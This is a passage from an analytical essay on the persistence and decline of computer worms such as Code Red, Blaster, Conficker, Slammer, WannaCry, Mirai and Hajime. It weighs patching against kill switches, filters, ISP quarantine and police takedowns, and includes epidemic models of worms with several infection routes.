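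Code Red then came back every month, and for a time each return was stronger than the last. Staniford and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that people were installing new servers with Windows 2000, which included the vulnerable web server by default. If so, people were adding vulnerable machines faster than owners were patching them.

Code Red II, released on 4 August 2001, used the same hole but was a different program. It suppressed the original Code Red for a while, then stopped on 1 October, as its author had programmed it to. The original then became more common again. Someone later released Code Red II again with a new stop date in October 2003, and it appeared once more in January 2004. A stop date therefore protects only temporarily, because anyone with a copy of the worm can change it.

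Nimda, which appeared on 18 September 2001, had no such stop date and spread in at least five ways. By early 2002, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had recorded attacks from 63,000 addresses infected with Nimda, 139,000 with Code Red and 125,000 with Code Red II. About 20,000 carried two of these worms and 1,000 carried all three. The Nimda figure is probably too low because the laboratory counted only attacks on web servers. Owners removed Nimda slowly, and both it and the original Code Red were still endemic more than two years after appearing.

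When Blaster struck in August 2003, about 80% of the remaining Code Red II infections disappeared. Owners who patched or rebuilt their machines because of Blaster probably removed the older worm at the same time.

Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft published the patch. A network telescope covering 1/256 of all internet addresses recorded its rise and fall. The number of infected addresses initially doubled about every nine minutes and peaked at nearly 15,000 an hour. It began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and kept falling for about four days, with a half-life of about 12 hours. Some of this decline came from organisations blocking the worm's traffic, so the half-life does not reflect patching and cleaning alone.

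The hourly count of infected addresses levelled off. If it had kept halving every 12 hours, it would have been below one after a week. In August and September 2004, the telescope still recorded up to 500 infected addresses an hour, about 3% of the peak. Over those two months it recorded more than 200,000 different addresses in about 90,000 local blocks of 256 addresses each.

Most of these infections were probably not left over from the first outbreak. Of the blocks with infected machines in 2004, 73% had shown none during the 2003 outbreak. Address changes within a local network cannot explain this, because the new address would usually be in the same block. Some computers had no doubt moved to other networks, but the worm also seems to have kept infecting new machines as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones.

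In January 2004 Microsoft released a tool that removed Blaster and installed the patch. The company reported that the tool cleaned 8 million computers that month, yet the telescope's count barely changed. Even at the height of the outbreak, the telescope had recorded only about 106,000 addresses in a day, and firewall logs collected from other networks had recorded 208,000. Nearly 95% of the networks on the internet showed no Blaster activity in either source.

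Microsoft's figure is so much larger than the telescope's that either the telescope missed most infected machines, perhaps because firewalls kept their traffic inside local networks, or Microsoft counted something other than Blaster infections. The tool evidently did not reach many of the machines still visible from outside. eWeek reported in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day in 2005.

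### Does a worm population keep falling at the same rate?

The Conficker data cannot show that the worm kept declining at 37% a year. At that rate, its population would have fallen to about a sixth of its peak between the end of 2010 and September 2014. Over that range, a steady exponential decline looks much like one that is starting to level off. The curve fit the data very closely overall in every country, but partly because it matched the rise and the peak so well.

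There is also a mathematical reason to expect the decline to slow. Suppose two countries start with equal numbers of infections, and one loses 50% a year and the other 23%. After six years, the first has 1.6% of its infections left and the second has 21%. Nearly all the remaining infections are in the second country, so the combined total now falls at close to 23% a year. The same thing happens within a country if some owners clean their machines promptly and others hardly ever do.

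Later counts give some support for a slowdown in the worm's decline. A population of one million in September 2014, shrinking at the median rate, would have been about 570,000 in late 2015 and 100,000 by July 2019. Cluley cited a Working Group estimate of more than 600,000 infected addresses seven years after the outbreak, which is close to the prediction. But Bekker reported in 2019 that the worm might still control as many as 500,000 machines. That is five times the prediction, but it is an upper estimate, and it is unclear when or how anyone measured it.

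Detection counts from the security company Trend Micro's products also suggest that the worm's decline levelled off. *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives about 2.6 million detections for 2012 and 1.8 million for 2013. Detections fell to under 300,000 in 2014 and were about the same in 2015. Monthly detections stayed above 20,000 in 2016 and 2017, or at least 240,000 a year. If detections had fallen by 37% a year from the 2014 level, there would have been about 70,000 in 2017.

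Detection counts are an imperfect measure of infected machines, however, because one infected computer can cause many detections by repeatedly trying to spread to protected ones, and the company's customers may have changed over the years. Still, government, manufacturing and healthcare accounted for 34% of detections in 2016 and 41% in 2017. These organisations often run old systems that are hard to replace, so the rise fits the idea that remaining infections were increasingly in places where cleanup was slow.

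Some malware populations hardly shrink. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked two populations of infected internet-connected devices, Hajime and Mozi, for eight months. Hajime lost an average of 11.5 devices a day and Mozi lost 1.3, so both were nearly stable. New infections may have replaced the devices that owners cleaned, or the same devices may have stayed infected and only appeared to leave and return when they rebooted. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the stability, because more than half of each population were long-lasting infections.

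At the median rate of decline, only about 3,000 of the million machines infected with Conficker in 2014 would still carry it in December 2026. There is no recent worldwide count to compare with this, but the worm is still spreading in industrial networks. Carhart and Hoff, investigators at the industrial security company Dragos, describe finding it when factories and utilities first install monitoring equipment (*Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, 2026). Carhart's blog post *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) adds that it is not uncommon to find 10 to 70 different worms in one such network.

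Companies call Dragos when they have found or suspect an infection, so these reports can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They do show why sinkholes would miss some of the remaining machines. An isolated industrial network may have no internet connection, so its infected computers never reach a sinkhole while the worm keeps spreading inside.

Patching is also much harder there than on an office computer. Some control systems run versions of Windows that no longer receive updates, and replacing them can mean stopping production and recertifying the whole system. Even when a suitable patch exists, operators may have only one or two chances a year to install it. Antivirus software may not run on the old machines, or the equipment supplier may forbid it.

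Removing the worm without closing the hole often fails, because a contractor's laptop or a USB stick can bring it back. Some companies contact Dragos only after their second or third cleanup has failed. Carhart and Hoff therefore advise owners to control these routes before cleaning, and sometimes to leave the worm in place and monitor it until they can safely shut the system down.

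## What else has stopped worms besides patching?

Several worms disappeared much faster than Conficker did, and patching explains little of the difference. Two of them stopped on dates written into their code. Witty destroyed the machines it ran on, and the first version of WannaCry stopped spreading once a researcher registered a web address. In epidemic models, such events either lower the spread rate or shorten the time an infected machine can infect others. The vulnerability usually remains, so the same worm or another one can exploit it later.

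### Worms with an expiry date

Code Red II stopped spreading on 1 October 2001, as Staniford and colleagues saw from the attacks on a laboratory in Berkeley. (The security company F-Secure's *Worm:W32/CodeRed.F*, a description of a later version, puts the end in late 2002, but the laboratory's counts support the earlier date.)

Code Red II's stop date did not repair the servers it had infected. The worm had also opened a back door on each one, and Nimda used those back doors as one of its five ways in. An owner who only waited for October therefore left the server open to other worms through both the original flaw and the back door.

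A new version of the worm, which appeared 17 months later on 11 March 2003, gives some idea of what patching had achieved. It differed from the old one by two bytes. Fisher (2003) reported in *Code Red II Variant on the Prowl* that its stop date was thousands of years away, but that it had so far infected only a few machines because most administrators had patched their servers after the first outbreaks. A week later Johannes Ullrich, who ran DShield, a service that collects firewall logs from many networks, counted about twice as many sources as usual scanning for web servers, and he thought the new version was the likely reason. There were therefore far fewer vulnerable servers than in 2001, but still enough for the worm to grow.

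This version also died out, in October 2003, instead of lasting for thousands of years. Ullrich understood that only the year in the date check had changed, so the check on the month may still have applied, which would explain the timing. So the stop date ended the first outbreak, and patching kept the second one small until another stop date ended it too.

Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster, and its author seems to have meant it as a cure. According to *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003), it entered through the same security hole as Blaster, removed Blaster if it was there and tried to download Microsoft's patch. Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the machines infected with Welchia. After 1 January 2004, a date check made the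 worm remove itself from the rest as they restarted, and network traffic returned to normal.

By then Welchia had been spreading for about four and a half months. If owners cleaned 20–30% of the infected machines in that time, the infected population had a half-life of about nine to fourteen months. The 20–30% figure is one operator's estimate, and he gave no method, but the resulting half-life is not far from the 77 weeks measured for Conficker in the median country. Without its expiry date, Welchia would probably have faded about as slowly as other worms.

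Welchia's expiry left machines in a better state than Code Red II's did, because machines that Welchia had patched went straight from infected to removed, at least for the vulnerability Blaster exploited.

### Witty destroyed the machines it ran on

Witty spread through a flaw in firewall software from Internet Security Systems. The company announced the flaw and issued corrected versions on 18 March 2004, and the worm appeared the next evening. At most about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, and their owners cared enough about security to have bought a firewall. Witty still infected most of them within about 45 minutes, according to network telescope measurements in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004).

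Each copy of the Witty worm alternated between sending 20,000 packets to random addresses and overwriting a random piece of the hard disk, until the machine crashed or somebody restarted it. Twelve hours after the outbreak began, half of the infected machines had stopped sending packets. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the disk damage, with network filters and cleanup playing a smaller but important part. The true fall may have been smaller, because a machine that reconnected under a new address would have looked like one that had stopped.

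The damage Witty did to infected machines came much too late to limit the outbreak, which stopped growing because the worm ran out of machines to infect. With 12,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine needed about 358,000 tries on average to find a new victim. The average infected machine sent 357 packets a second, so that took about 17 minutes. The worm could have died out only if machines had crashed faster than that, but half of them were still running after 12 hours.

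Patching could not have stopped the worm in time. Each copy could have infected an average of about 43 other machines in 12 hours if every target had still been vulnerable, so owners would have had to patch roughly 98% of the vulnerable machines within a day. In Rescorla's survey of web servers, 16% had the fix after one day.

Patches cannot protect people when a worm follows the announcement of a flaw by a day, as Witty did. Shannon and Moore concluded from Witty that the patch model for internet security "has failed spectacularly", since even owners who had done what experts advise were infected. But Witty is little evidence against patching when owners have weeks to do it, as they did before Code Red and Conficker.

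### Filters and the sudden fall of Slammer

Slammer never wrote itself to the disk, so restarting a server removed it. In the first hours this did little good, because the worm's copies were together trying every address on the internet about once every 78 seconds, and an unpatched server would have been reinfected almost as soon as it restarted.

Network operators ended the Slammer crisis by blocking the type of traffic the worm used, UDP packets to port 1434, and by disconnecting infected machines. John Kristoff, who ran a university network in Chicago at the time, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that operators recommended such filters almost immediately, but that the instability lasted many hours, until enough networks had installed them. Some large providers objected that their job was to deliver packets, not inspect them, but many installed temporary filters anyway.

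A filter lowers the spread rate, k, without changing the machines behind it. Infections fall when the share of the pool still vulnerable is below γ/k, so cutting k by nine-tenths makes that threshold ten times as large. Filters also make restarts useful, because a cleaned server stays clean longer, which gives its owner time to patch.

Kristoff's own university set a more general limit, allowing each part of its network to send UDP traffic to the outside at no more than a tenth of a link's capacity. Almost no ordinary program needed more than that. An infected machine could still scan, but much more slowly, and operators noticed it as soon as it reached the limit. The limit worked only where staff maintained it, which they did not always do.

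Slammer then persisted for eight years on a small number of machines. In October 2010, volunteers from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks, tried to clear it by finding the owners of infected machines in their logs and contacting them. Liston (2010), in *SQL Slammer Clean-up*, tracked the result with sensors on at least two blocks of 65,536 unused addresses each. Of 47 sources that had appeared on more than ten days that month, about 13 seemed to have gone quiet by the end. But the daily count of infected sources rose from 54 to 79. The rise may be chance, because the first count was unusually low, but the effort did not visibly reduce the number of infected machines.

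Four months later, Slammer traffic collapsed. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) reported that the worm had been attacking at least 200,000 of the company's monitored computers a day, until the number fell to roughly a tenth on 9 March 2011 and then settled at about 15,000. The number of machines sending the attacks fell from 711 in almost 50 countries on 8 March to 296 in 18 countries on 12 March.

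DShield's daily logs show the same collapse. Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, listed 140 sources and 60,921 records on 8 March, and 49 sources and 1,411 records on 11 March. Records fell by 98% and sources by 65%, so the machines that stopped sending were mostly the busiest ones. Similarly, a reader in Germany reported that a single address had sent two-thirds of the last Slammer traffic his network recorded.

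Several explanations were in circulation, and none of them is satisfactory:

- The earthquake in Japan came on 11 March, after the fall had begun. Kaspersky had also seen only about 150 attacked machines there beforehand.
- Microsoft released its monthly patches on 8 March, but none of them concerned the database software. Installing any update that forced a restart would have cleared the worm from memory, yet earlier monthly updates had caused no such drop.
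- An internet provider may have started to filter the traffic. Kaspersky rejected this because attacks fell in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain at once, and no known provider operated in all of them.
- The volunteers' cleanup may have had a delayed effect. Shortt hoped so, but nothing in the October figures suggests it.

Kaspersky's objection to the filter is weaker than it looks, because Slammer scanned addresses all over the world. If a few machines sent most of the packets, blocking or disconnecting them would have reduced attacks in every country on the same day. But that would not explain why the number of sources also halved. The cause is still unknown, and the timing does not support the idea that owners suddenly patched a hole from 2002.

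By early 2023, Slammer had effectively disappeared. Kristoff recorded traffic on about 300 widely spread systems for several weeks and received no copies of the worm. A machine scanning at Slammer's early average of 4,000 tries a second would hit one of 300 addresses about once an hour, so even one infected machine with an open connection should have shown up hundreds of times. It could have gone unnoticed only if it was behind a filter, was in a private network, or never tried those addresses because of the flaw in the worm's random number generator. Many of the filters from 2003 are still in place.

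### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. Each copy first tried to reach an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer, a feature called a kill switch. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher following the outbreak, registered the address. The title of his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), suggests he did not know that this would stop the worm. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) write that the attack ended seven hours after it started. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage, and that worst-case versions of it and of NotPetya, a similar worm released a month later, could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion.

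The switch made new copies shut down, but it did not clean or patch anything and worked only while the address stayed online. Attackers tried to knock the address offline with junk traffic, and French police seized two of the servers behind it because they thought it was helping the worm.

Machines were still contacting the web address ten months after the outbreak. Bisson (2018) reports that the security firm Kryptos Logic counted about 100 million connections from 2.7 million internet addresses in March 2018. As with Conficker, the number of internet addresses can differ from the number of machines. If every machine had received a new internet address each day, the month's count would be roughly 30 times too high, and there would have been fewer than 100,000 machines. The true number is probably somewhere between that and 2.7 million.

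Other versions had no working kill switch. On 15 May 2017, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) described a sample that checked a different address, which the company registered at once. A version that skipped the check had appeared the day before and later became the most widespread, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In 2019, Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* distinguished more than 12,000 variants. That August, Sophos products blocked 4.3 million attempts to spread the worm to protected computers. Sophos examined some 2,700 samples, which accounted for 98% of the detections, and all of them bypassed the kill switch.

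However, the file encryption was broken in all of those samples. Computer Weekly describes the broken versions as a somewhat effective, if ill-advised, vaccine, because a machine that carries one is less likely to catch a working version. Much of what limited WannaCry's damage was therefore luck, first in the kill switch and then in the damaged copies that replaced the original.

Patching could have prevented the WannaCry outbreak, since the patch was two months old when the worm appeared. It would also stop the later variants, which still depend on the hole it closes. Blocked infection attempts are a poor measure of how many machines carry the worm, but millions of them in a month, more than two years after the patch, show that many owners had never installed it.

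### Quarantining infected customers

Mirai infects devices such as cameras, home routers and storage boxes, largely by trying factory passwords. It normally lives only in memory, so switching a device off and on removes it, but the device can then catch it again. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this with seven vulnerable devices, three times each. Restarting cleared the worm from all of them. Once back on the internet, six caught it again within an hour on average, and the router did in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed one.

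The same researchers then worked with a medium-sized European internet provider to study cleanup in people's homes. The provider quarantined customers whose devices carried Mirai, letting them open only 41 approved sites, such as online banking and antivirus pages. Any other page led to a notice about the infection and advice on removing it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days. The provider released everybody after 30 days.

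Between November 2017 and April 2018 the researchers randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or a control group that was not notified for 14 days. They tracked the infections with a network telescope, decoy devices and reports from Shadowserver. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection was gone within 14 days and did not reappear in the next 21. The table also includes three groups that were not part of the random assignment.

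| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice (not randomised) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

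Quarantine did better than the control group. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence from groups of this size. Email made no measurable difference, and only half of the interviewed customers in the email group remembered receiving the message. The rewritten notice was not clearly better than the old one.

If a device stays infected for 26 hours instead of 66, it has about 40% as much time to infect others, and the worm's reproduction number falls in the same proportion. In practice the reduction is larger, because a quarantined device cannot scan the internet.

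Three-quarters of the control group got rid of the infection without being warned. Restarts probably explain much of this. About 37% of the infections in that group disappeared within an hour, and business customers, who probably switch their equipment off less often, stayed infected three times as long. But restarts cannot explain why the devices stayed clean. Only five of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group showed an infection again in the following five months, although the laboratory devices were infected within minutes.

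Some customers did more than restart a device. About 40% of those in quarantine mentioned disconnecting one, compared with 7.5% of those who got an email. Others reset the router, which on some models closes the connections the worm uses to get in. Nearly a third also ran antivirus software on a PC, which has no effect on a camera. None of this accounts for the control group's results, and the researchers say they have no satisfactory explanation for them.

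The result is encouraging but hard to extend to the whole internet. The provider acted only on Shadowserver's reports, which on a given day covered about a tenth of the infected addresses the telescope detected in the provider's network. The daily number of infected customers fell from about 150 to under 80 during the trial, but quarantine can explain only part of that drop. Quarantine is also expensive. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home lost income. A provider pays these costs, while most of the benefit goes to other networks.

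Quarantine also seems to work for other malware. Among 1,208 customers of a medium-sized provider in 2017, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that 71% of those who could release themselves had cleaned up during their first quarantine. Mirai is still active, because new devices with weak passwords keep coming online and anyone can build a new version from its published code. *Zooming Into the Darknet* (2021), a study of network telescope data, records a large new outbreak that began on 6 September 2020, mostly in Egypt and India.

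### Using the operator's own channel

Police removed Emotet, a program criminals used to install other malware on people's computers, by sending a command through the network its operators had built. Emotet was not strictly a worm, because it spread mainly through email attachments that a user had to open. But its infected machines regularly took instructions from the operators' servers, as Conficker's were designed to do.

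On 27 January 2021, Europol announced that police from eight countries had taken over those servers. The US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021. When infected machines contacted the servers for instructions, the police now sent them a replacement file. The file cut each machine off from the operators and uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. According to the Justice Department, it did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

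This went further than the Conficker Working Group's effort, which cut off the operators but sent nothing to the infected machines. In November 2021, however, Emotet's operators, or people with access to their code, began to rebuild it by installing it on machines that another criminal network, TrickBot, already controlled.

Pursuing a worm's operator does two things that patching cannot. It stops orders to the infected machines, so criminals cannot use them to steal or to attack others, and it stops the operator from releasing a version that gets into machines in a new way. Someone else could still release such a version, because anybody with a copy of the worm can alter it.

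Arresting a worm's operator does not clean the infected machines. If the worm receives no commands, as was the case with Slammer, police also have no channel for removing it. Even finding the operator is often impractical. Halstead and Righetti point out that individual hackers released most of the large worms between 1998 and 2005, but states have carried out the recent major attacks, and police can rarely arrest another state's officials.

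### Should anyone release a worm that patches?

A worm that patches machines is attractive because it reaches the same ones a hostile worm would, including those whose owners never act. By contrast, during the Blaster outbreak, callers to Microsoft's free support line waited two hours, according to slides shown at NANOG, a group of network operators, and the company had helped 40,000 customers, a small number compared with the millions of vulnerable computers.

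Welchia is the best evidence of what happens in practice when one worm is used to fight another, and it counts against the idea. Blaster's rapid decline lasted about four days and ended before Welchia appeared, so Welchia did not cause it. Blaster was still scanning a year later. Welchia also made infected computers unstable and, according to Van Dussen, took down many networks. Most owners never removed it, so operators had to deal with its traffic until the end of the year.

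A second version followed on 12 February 2004 and removed Mydoom.A, a virus that spread by email. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) predicted that it would win the same "misplaced accolades" as the first. Mydoom.A was already programmed to stop spreading on the day the second version appeared.

A faulty patching worm is also hard to recall, because each copy acts on its own. Moore and colleagues note that early researchers gave up work on useful worms because a malfunction could have dire consequences. Patches can be faulty too, as the first OpenSSL fix of 2002 was. Some owners have good reasons to delay patching. A factory, for example, may be able to restart its control computers only once or twice a year, but a patching worm would restart them anyway.

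Running a program on somebody else's computer without permission is also a crime in most countries, whatever the program does. When Slammer's traffic collapsed in 2011, one reader of Shortt's post wondered whether someone had forcibly patched the infected servers, and argued that an owner who had ignored the worm for eight years would hardly notice. That may be true, but an undetected intruder could still break something, and the owner would have to deal with it.

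The Emotet operation avoided most of the practical problems. The police file went only to machines that were already infected and requesting instructions, so it needed no scanning, could not spread out of control and caused no congestion. Public authorities were accountable for it, though they too changed people's computers without asking first. This method can clean only the machines that an operator can reach, and it does not make any machine less vulnerable to infection.

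### What ended each outbreak

The last column asks whether owners could have ended or prevented the outbreak by patching and cleaning, given how fast they acted in practice.

| Malware | What stopped its growth | What reduced its population | Would patching alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red II | Probably a shortage of vulnerable servers | Its stop date, 1 October 2001 | Not in 2001, but by 2003 patching kept a re-release small |
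| Welchia | Unclear | Its expiry date, 1 January 2004 | Only slowly, with a half-life of perhaps nine to fourteen months |
| Witty | It ran out of targets in about 45 minutes | Crashes of infected machines, with some filtering and cleanup | No, because the patch was one day old |
| Slammer | Congestion, then a shortage of targets | Filters, disconnection and restarts, then an unexplained fall in 2011 | Not once it was spreading; six months of patching beforehand had left at least 75,000 machines open |
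| WannaCry | The kill switch, after about seven hours | Unclear; altered versions were still spreading in 2019 | Yes, if owners had used the two months before it appeared |
| Mirai | No single event; new outbreaks continue | Restarts, disconnected devices and quarantine | Only if owners also change factory passwords, and new devices keep arriving |
| Emotet (spread by email) | The police takeover of its servers in January 2021 | The police uninstaller, 25 April 2021 | No, because it relied on users opening attachments |

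## What changes when malware has more than one way in?

Patching a machine protects it from a worm only if the worm has no other way in. A worm with several ways in can infect more machines than it could through any one of them, and closing one may shrink the pool of vulnerable machines very little. If the worm's operator keeps adding new ways in, more machines become vulnerable while owners are still patching. How much this helps the worm depends on how often new ways in appear and whether the weaknesses are on different machines or on the same neglected ones.

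### Adding up the holes

Suppose that each hole is open on 2% of machines, and that having one hole makes a machine no more likely to have another. A machine lacks any given hole with probability 0.98 and lacks all n of them with probability 0.98^n, so the vulnerable share is

s = 1 − 0.98^n

One hole makes 2% of machines vulnerable, and eight make 14.9% vulnerable. The slow worm from the earlier example, which doubles about every three days and stays on a machine for 30 days, grows only if more than 14.5% of machines are vulnerable. Its reproduction number is 0.14 with one hole, 0.91 with seven and 1.03 with eight, so it needs all eight to sustain itself.

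The result changes if the holes are not independent. The last column of this table assumes that 10% of machines are neglected, and that each hole is open on a fifth of those machines and on no others.

| Ways in | Pool if every hole is on different machines | Pool if holes are independent | Pool if holes are only on neglected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 3.6% |
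| 4 | 8% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 16% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| 16 | 32% | 27.6% | 9.7% |

Holes in different products are on different machines, since no machine can have both a Windows flaw and a flaw in a router's software. If the holes are only on neglected machines, the pool of vulnerable machines can never exceed 10%, and the slow worm dies out however many holes it can use. But owners who don't patch their machines are probably also slow to clean infected ones. If they take 60 days instead of 30, the threshold falls to 7.2%, and eight holes are again enough for the worm to spread.

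The calculation also assumes that a copy of the worm can try eight ways in as quickly as one. If the worm has to divide a fixed number of tries among them, each try succeeds only 2% of the time, so it spreads no faster at first than it would with one way in. It can still reach more machines in the end, because more machines are vulnerable to at least one of the eight.

### Do the same machines have all the holes?

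Malware infections overlap far more than they would if they were independent. Of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, 6% also appeared in the Conficker logs on the same day. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues, 2012) puts the number of systems using Microsoft's products at more than a billion. With nearly a million Conficker infections, the overlap would have been about 0.1% if the two infections were independent. Some of the difference may arise because both infections were common in the same countries.

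Shin and Gu found in *Conficker and Beyond* that three address ranges held about 87% of the 24.9 million addresses that contacted Conficker sinkholes in the first eight days of January 2010. They also report that 20 networks held 53% of the addresses, but the counts they list for those networks add up to only 32%. Either figure means that a few networks had a large share of the infections, though providers that often change their customers' addresses would appear to have more infections than they did.

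The locations of the clusters varied between outbreaks. Shin and Gu compared the networks with the most Conficker infections with those listed in earlier studies of botnets, which are groups of infected machines under one operator's control. Five of the ten networks with the most infections in a botnet of 2004 to 2006 were American, while Conficker's top 20 included none from the United States. Two large Chinese networks appeared in every list. Neglect therefore seems to persist in some networks, but which machines are vulnerable also depends on the malware and the year. When all the holes are in similar machines, the pool of machines vulnerable to a worm with many ways in probably lies between the table's independent and neglected columns.

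### How Conficker got in after the patch

Conficker's operators added new ways for the worm to spread five weeks after its release. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran found in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that the first version relied only on the Windows hole that Microsoft had patched in October 2008. The second, released on 29 December, could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

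By early February 2009, fewer than 1 million addresses were active with the first version and fewer than 3 million with the second. Porras and colleagues thought the two new routes had probably contributed a great deal to the second version's success. One reason may be that the original route was quite narrow. A machine could catch the worm through the hole only if it was unpatched and no firewall blocked the relevant service. A mistake in the worm's random number generator also left more than three-quarters of all addresses unscanned. A USB stick could carry the second version past these obstacles. However, the second version also disabled some security products, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new routes.

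Three years later, most of the attacks Microsoft detected did not use the hole. Batchelder and colleagues analysed three weeks of reports from computers running Microsoft's security software.

| Computers | Passwords or stolen logins | Windows hole | USB stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| Home, Windows XP | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Home, Windows 7 | 85% | none | 15% |
| Business, Windows XP | 88% | 12% | none |
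| Business, Windows 7 | 100% | none | none |

(In the first row, the remaining incidents were infections that were already there when the owner installed the software.)

Patching the remaining machines would thus have done little for businesses. If the shares in the first row applied to new infections generally, closing the hole everywhere would have prevented about a quarter of them. Windows 7 never had the hole, but the worm could still get into it with a password. The USB column probably understates how important that route was originally, because a Microsoft update in February 2011 had stopped Windows from automatically running programs on a USB stick.

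News reports gave a higher figure for passwords, with Dark Reading (2012) attributing 92% of Conficker infections to weak or stolen passwords and 8% to unpatched systems. Its figures for individual versions of Windows match those for business computers, so the 92% probably describes businesses only. The data also come from computers with antivirus software whose owners had agreed to share reports. Machines without it may have caught the worm in other ways.

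A strong password does not fully close this route, because the worm could also use the login of whoever was using the infected machine. According to Dark Reading, an administrator who logged in to an infected computer to clean it could give Conficker access to other machines on the network. Batchelder and colleagues describe another common cleanup failure, in which antivirus software removes the worm from a shared folder but an infected computer soon writes it back.

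### What new ways in did for Hajime

Hajime is a cleaner test because researchers were counting its infected devices when its operator added new ways in. Like Mirai, it at first got into devices by trying factory passwords. Its operator can send new code to every infected device through a peer-to-peer network. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, counted its active devices in 20-minute windows from January to May 2018. They identified devices by the encryption keys Hajime generates, which avoids the errors of counting IP addresses.

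| Time (2018) | Active infected devices |
|---|---|
| January to 24 March | about 40,000 |
| First hour of 25 March, after an update that exploited a flaw in MikroTik routers | 71,026 |
| Start of 26 March | 93,467 |
| 9 May, 31 hours after an update for another type of router | 95,746 |
| 31 May | 42,042 |

The March update more than doubled the number of infected devices in about a day and a half. Growth can be this fast because malware that gains a new way in spreads from the devices it has already infected. About 42,000 devices were infected before the update, and most of them fetched the new code soon after midnight and began looking for the new weakness at about the same time.

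This head start makes patching much less effective. In the model of patching without cleaning, if owners patch 20% of the pool an hour, a worm as fast as Code Red reaches about 5% of machines when it starts on 1 in 100,000, and about 55% when it starts on 1 in 100. An operator who already controls many machines can therefore use a hole that would be of little use to someone starting from scratch. The flaws that Hajime began exploiting in May had been public for only ten days.

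Hajime's two updates mostly reached different devices. In Russia, the number of infected devices rose from roughly 500 to nearly 6,000 within ten hours of the March update, while it barely changed in South Korea, Turkey and Mexico. After the May update, Mexico had the largest share of new infections. Hajime's new ways in were therefore close to the case in the first column of the table of pools, where each one adds its full share.

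By the end of May the population had fallen back to near its starting level, despite two new ways in. Herwig and colleagues believe the malware had quickly infected most of the devices vulnerable to each attack, leaving few new ones to replace those that dropped out. Half of the infections ended within about five hours, in many cases probably because the device restarted. Each new way in thus produced a surge, but the malware would have needed a steady supply of them to keep its population high.

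Weak passwords let malware keep finding targets for years without a new software flaw. In 2012 an unknown researcher's botnet, Carna, took over about 420,000 devices that had empty or factory passwords. Four years later Mirai, which spread largely the same way, held 200,000 to 300,000 devices before declining to about 100,000 in 2017.

### When new ways in keep arriving

Suppose that a worm gains a new ways in per unit of time, that each is open on a share p of machines at first, and that owners close them at rate μ. The average machine then has a·p/μ open ways in at any moment. If they are independent, the share of machines with at least one is

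s = 1 − e^(−a·p/μ)

This share does not fall over time, however diligently owners patch, because new holes replace the ones they close. The worm can persist if s stays above γ/k, the threshold for a worm that exploits a single hole.

If each new hole is open on 10% of machines at first and that share halves every 30 days, the slow worm described earlier needs about 13 new holes a year to keep spreading. It would need about 26 if owners patched twice as fast, or about 29 if they instead cleaned infected machines in 15 days rather than 30. Cleaning helps a little more here because it works against every way in, including those that nobody has found yet.

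Machines that are never patched enlarge the pool of vulnerable machines. With 12 new holes a year and every machine eventually patched, the pool would settle at about 13%, just too small for the slow worm to keep spreading. If 6% of the machines exposed to each hole never get the patch, and these are different machines each time, the pool reaches about 19% after a year and keeps growing. If the same owners neglect every patch, it levels off at about 18%.

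The pool of vulnerable machines also has to stay small until the infected ones are cleaned. Even with no vulnerable machines left, 10,000 infected machines would take about nine months to dwindle to one if owners took 30 days on average to clean them. If the malware gains a new way in during those months, the remaining infected machines can spread it to a fresh pool. If cleaning took one day on average, the same decline would take about nine days, leaving the operator less time to find another way in.

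### How influenza escapes immunity

Influenza persists by a similar process. People who recover from one strain are largely immune to it, but the virus keeps changing its surface proteins, and a strain that has changed enough can infect them again. Yan, Neher and Shraiman (2019), in *Phylodynamic theory of persistence, extinction and speciation of rapidly adapting pathogens*, worked out when such a pathogen goes extinct.

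Their model is an SIR model with many strains. Recovery from one strain gives partial protection against another. This protection decays as e^(−x/d), where x is the number of mutations between the two strains. The constant d is the range of cross-immunity, the number of mutations at which protection has fallen to about 37% of its original strength.

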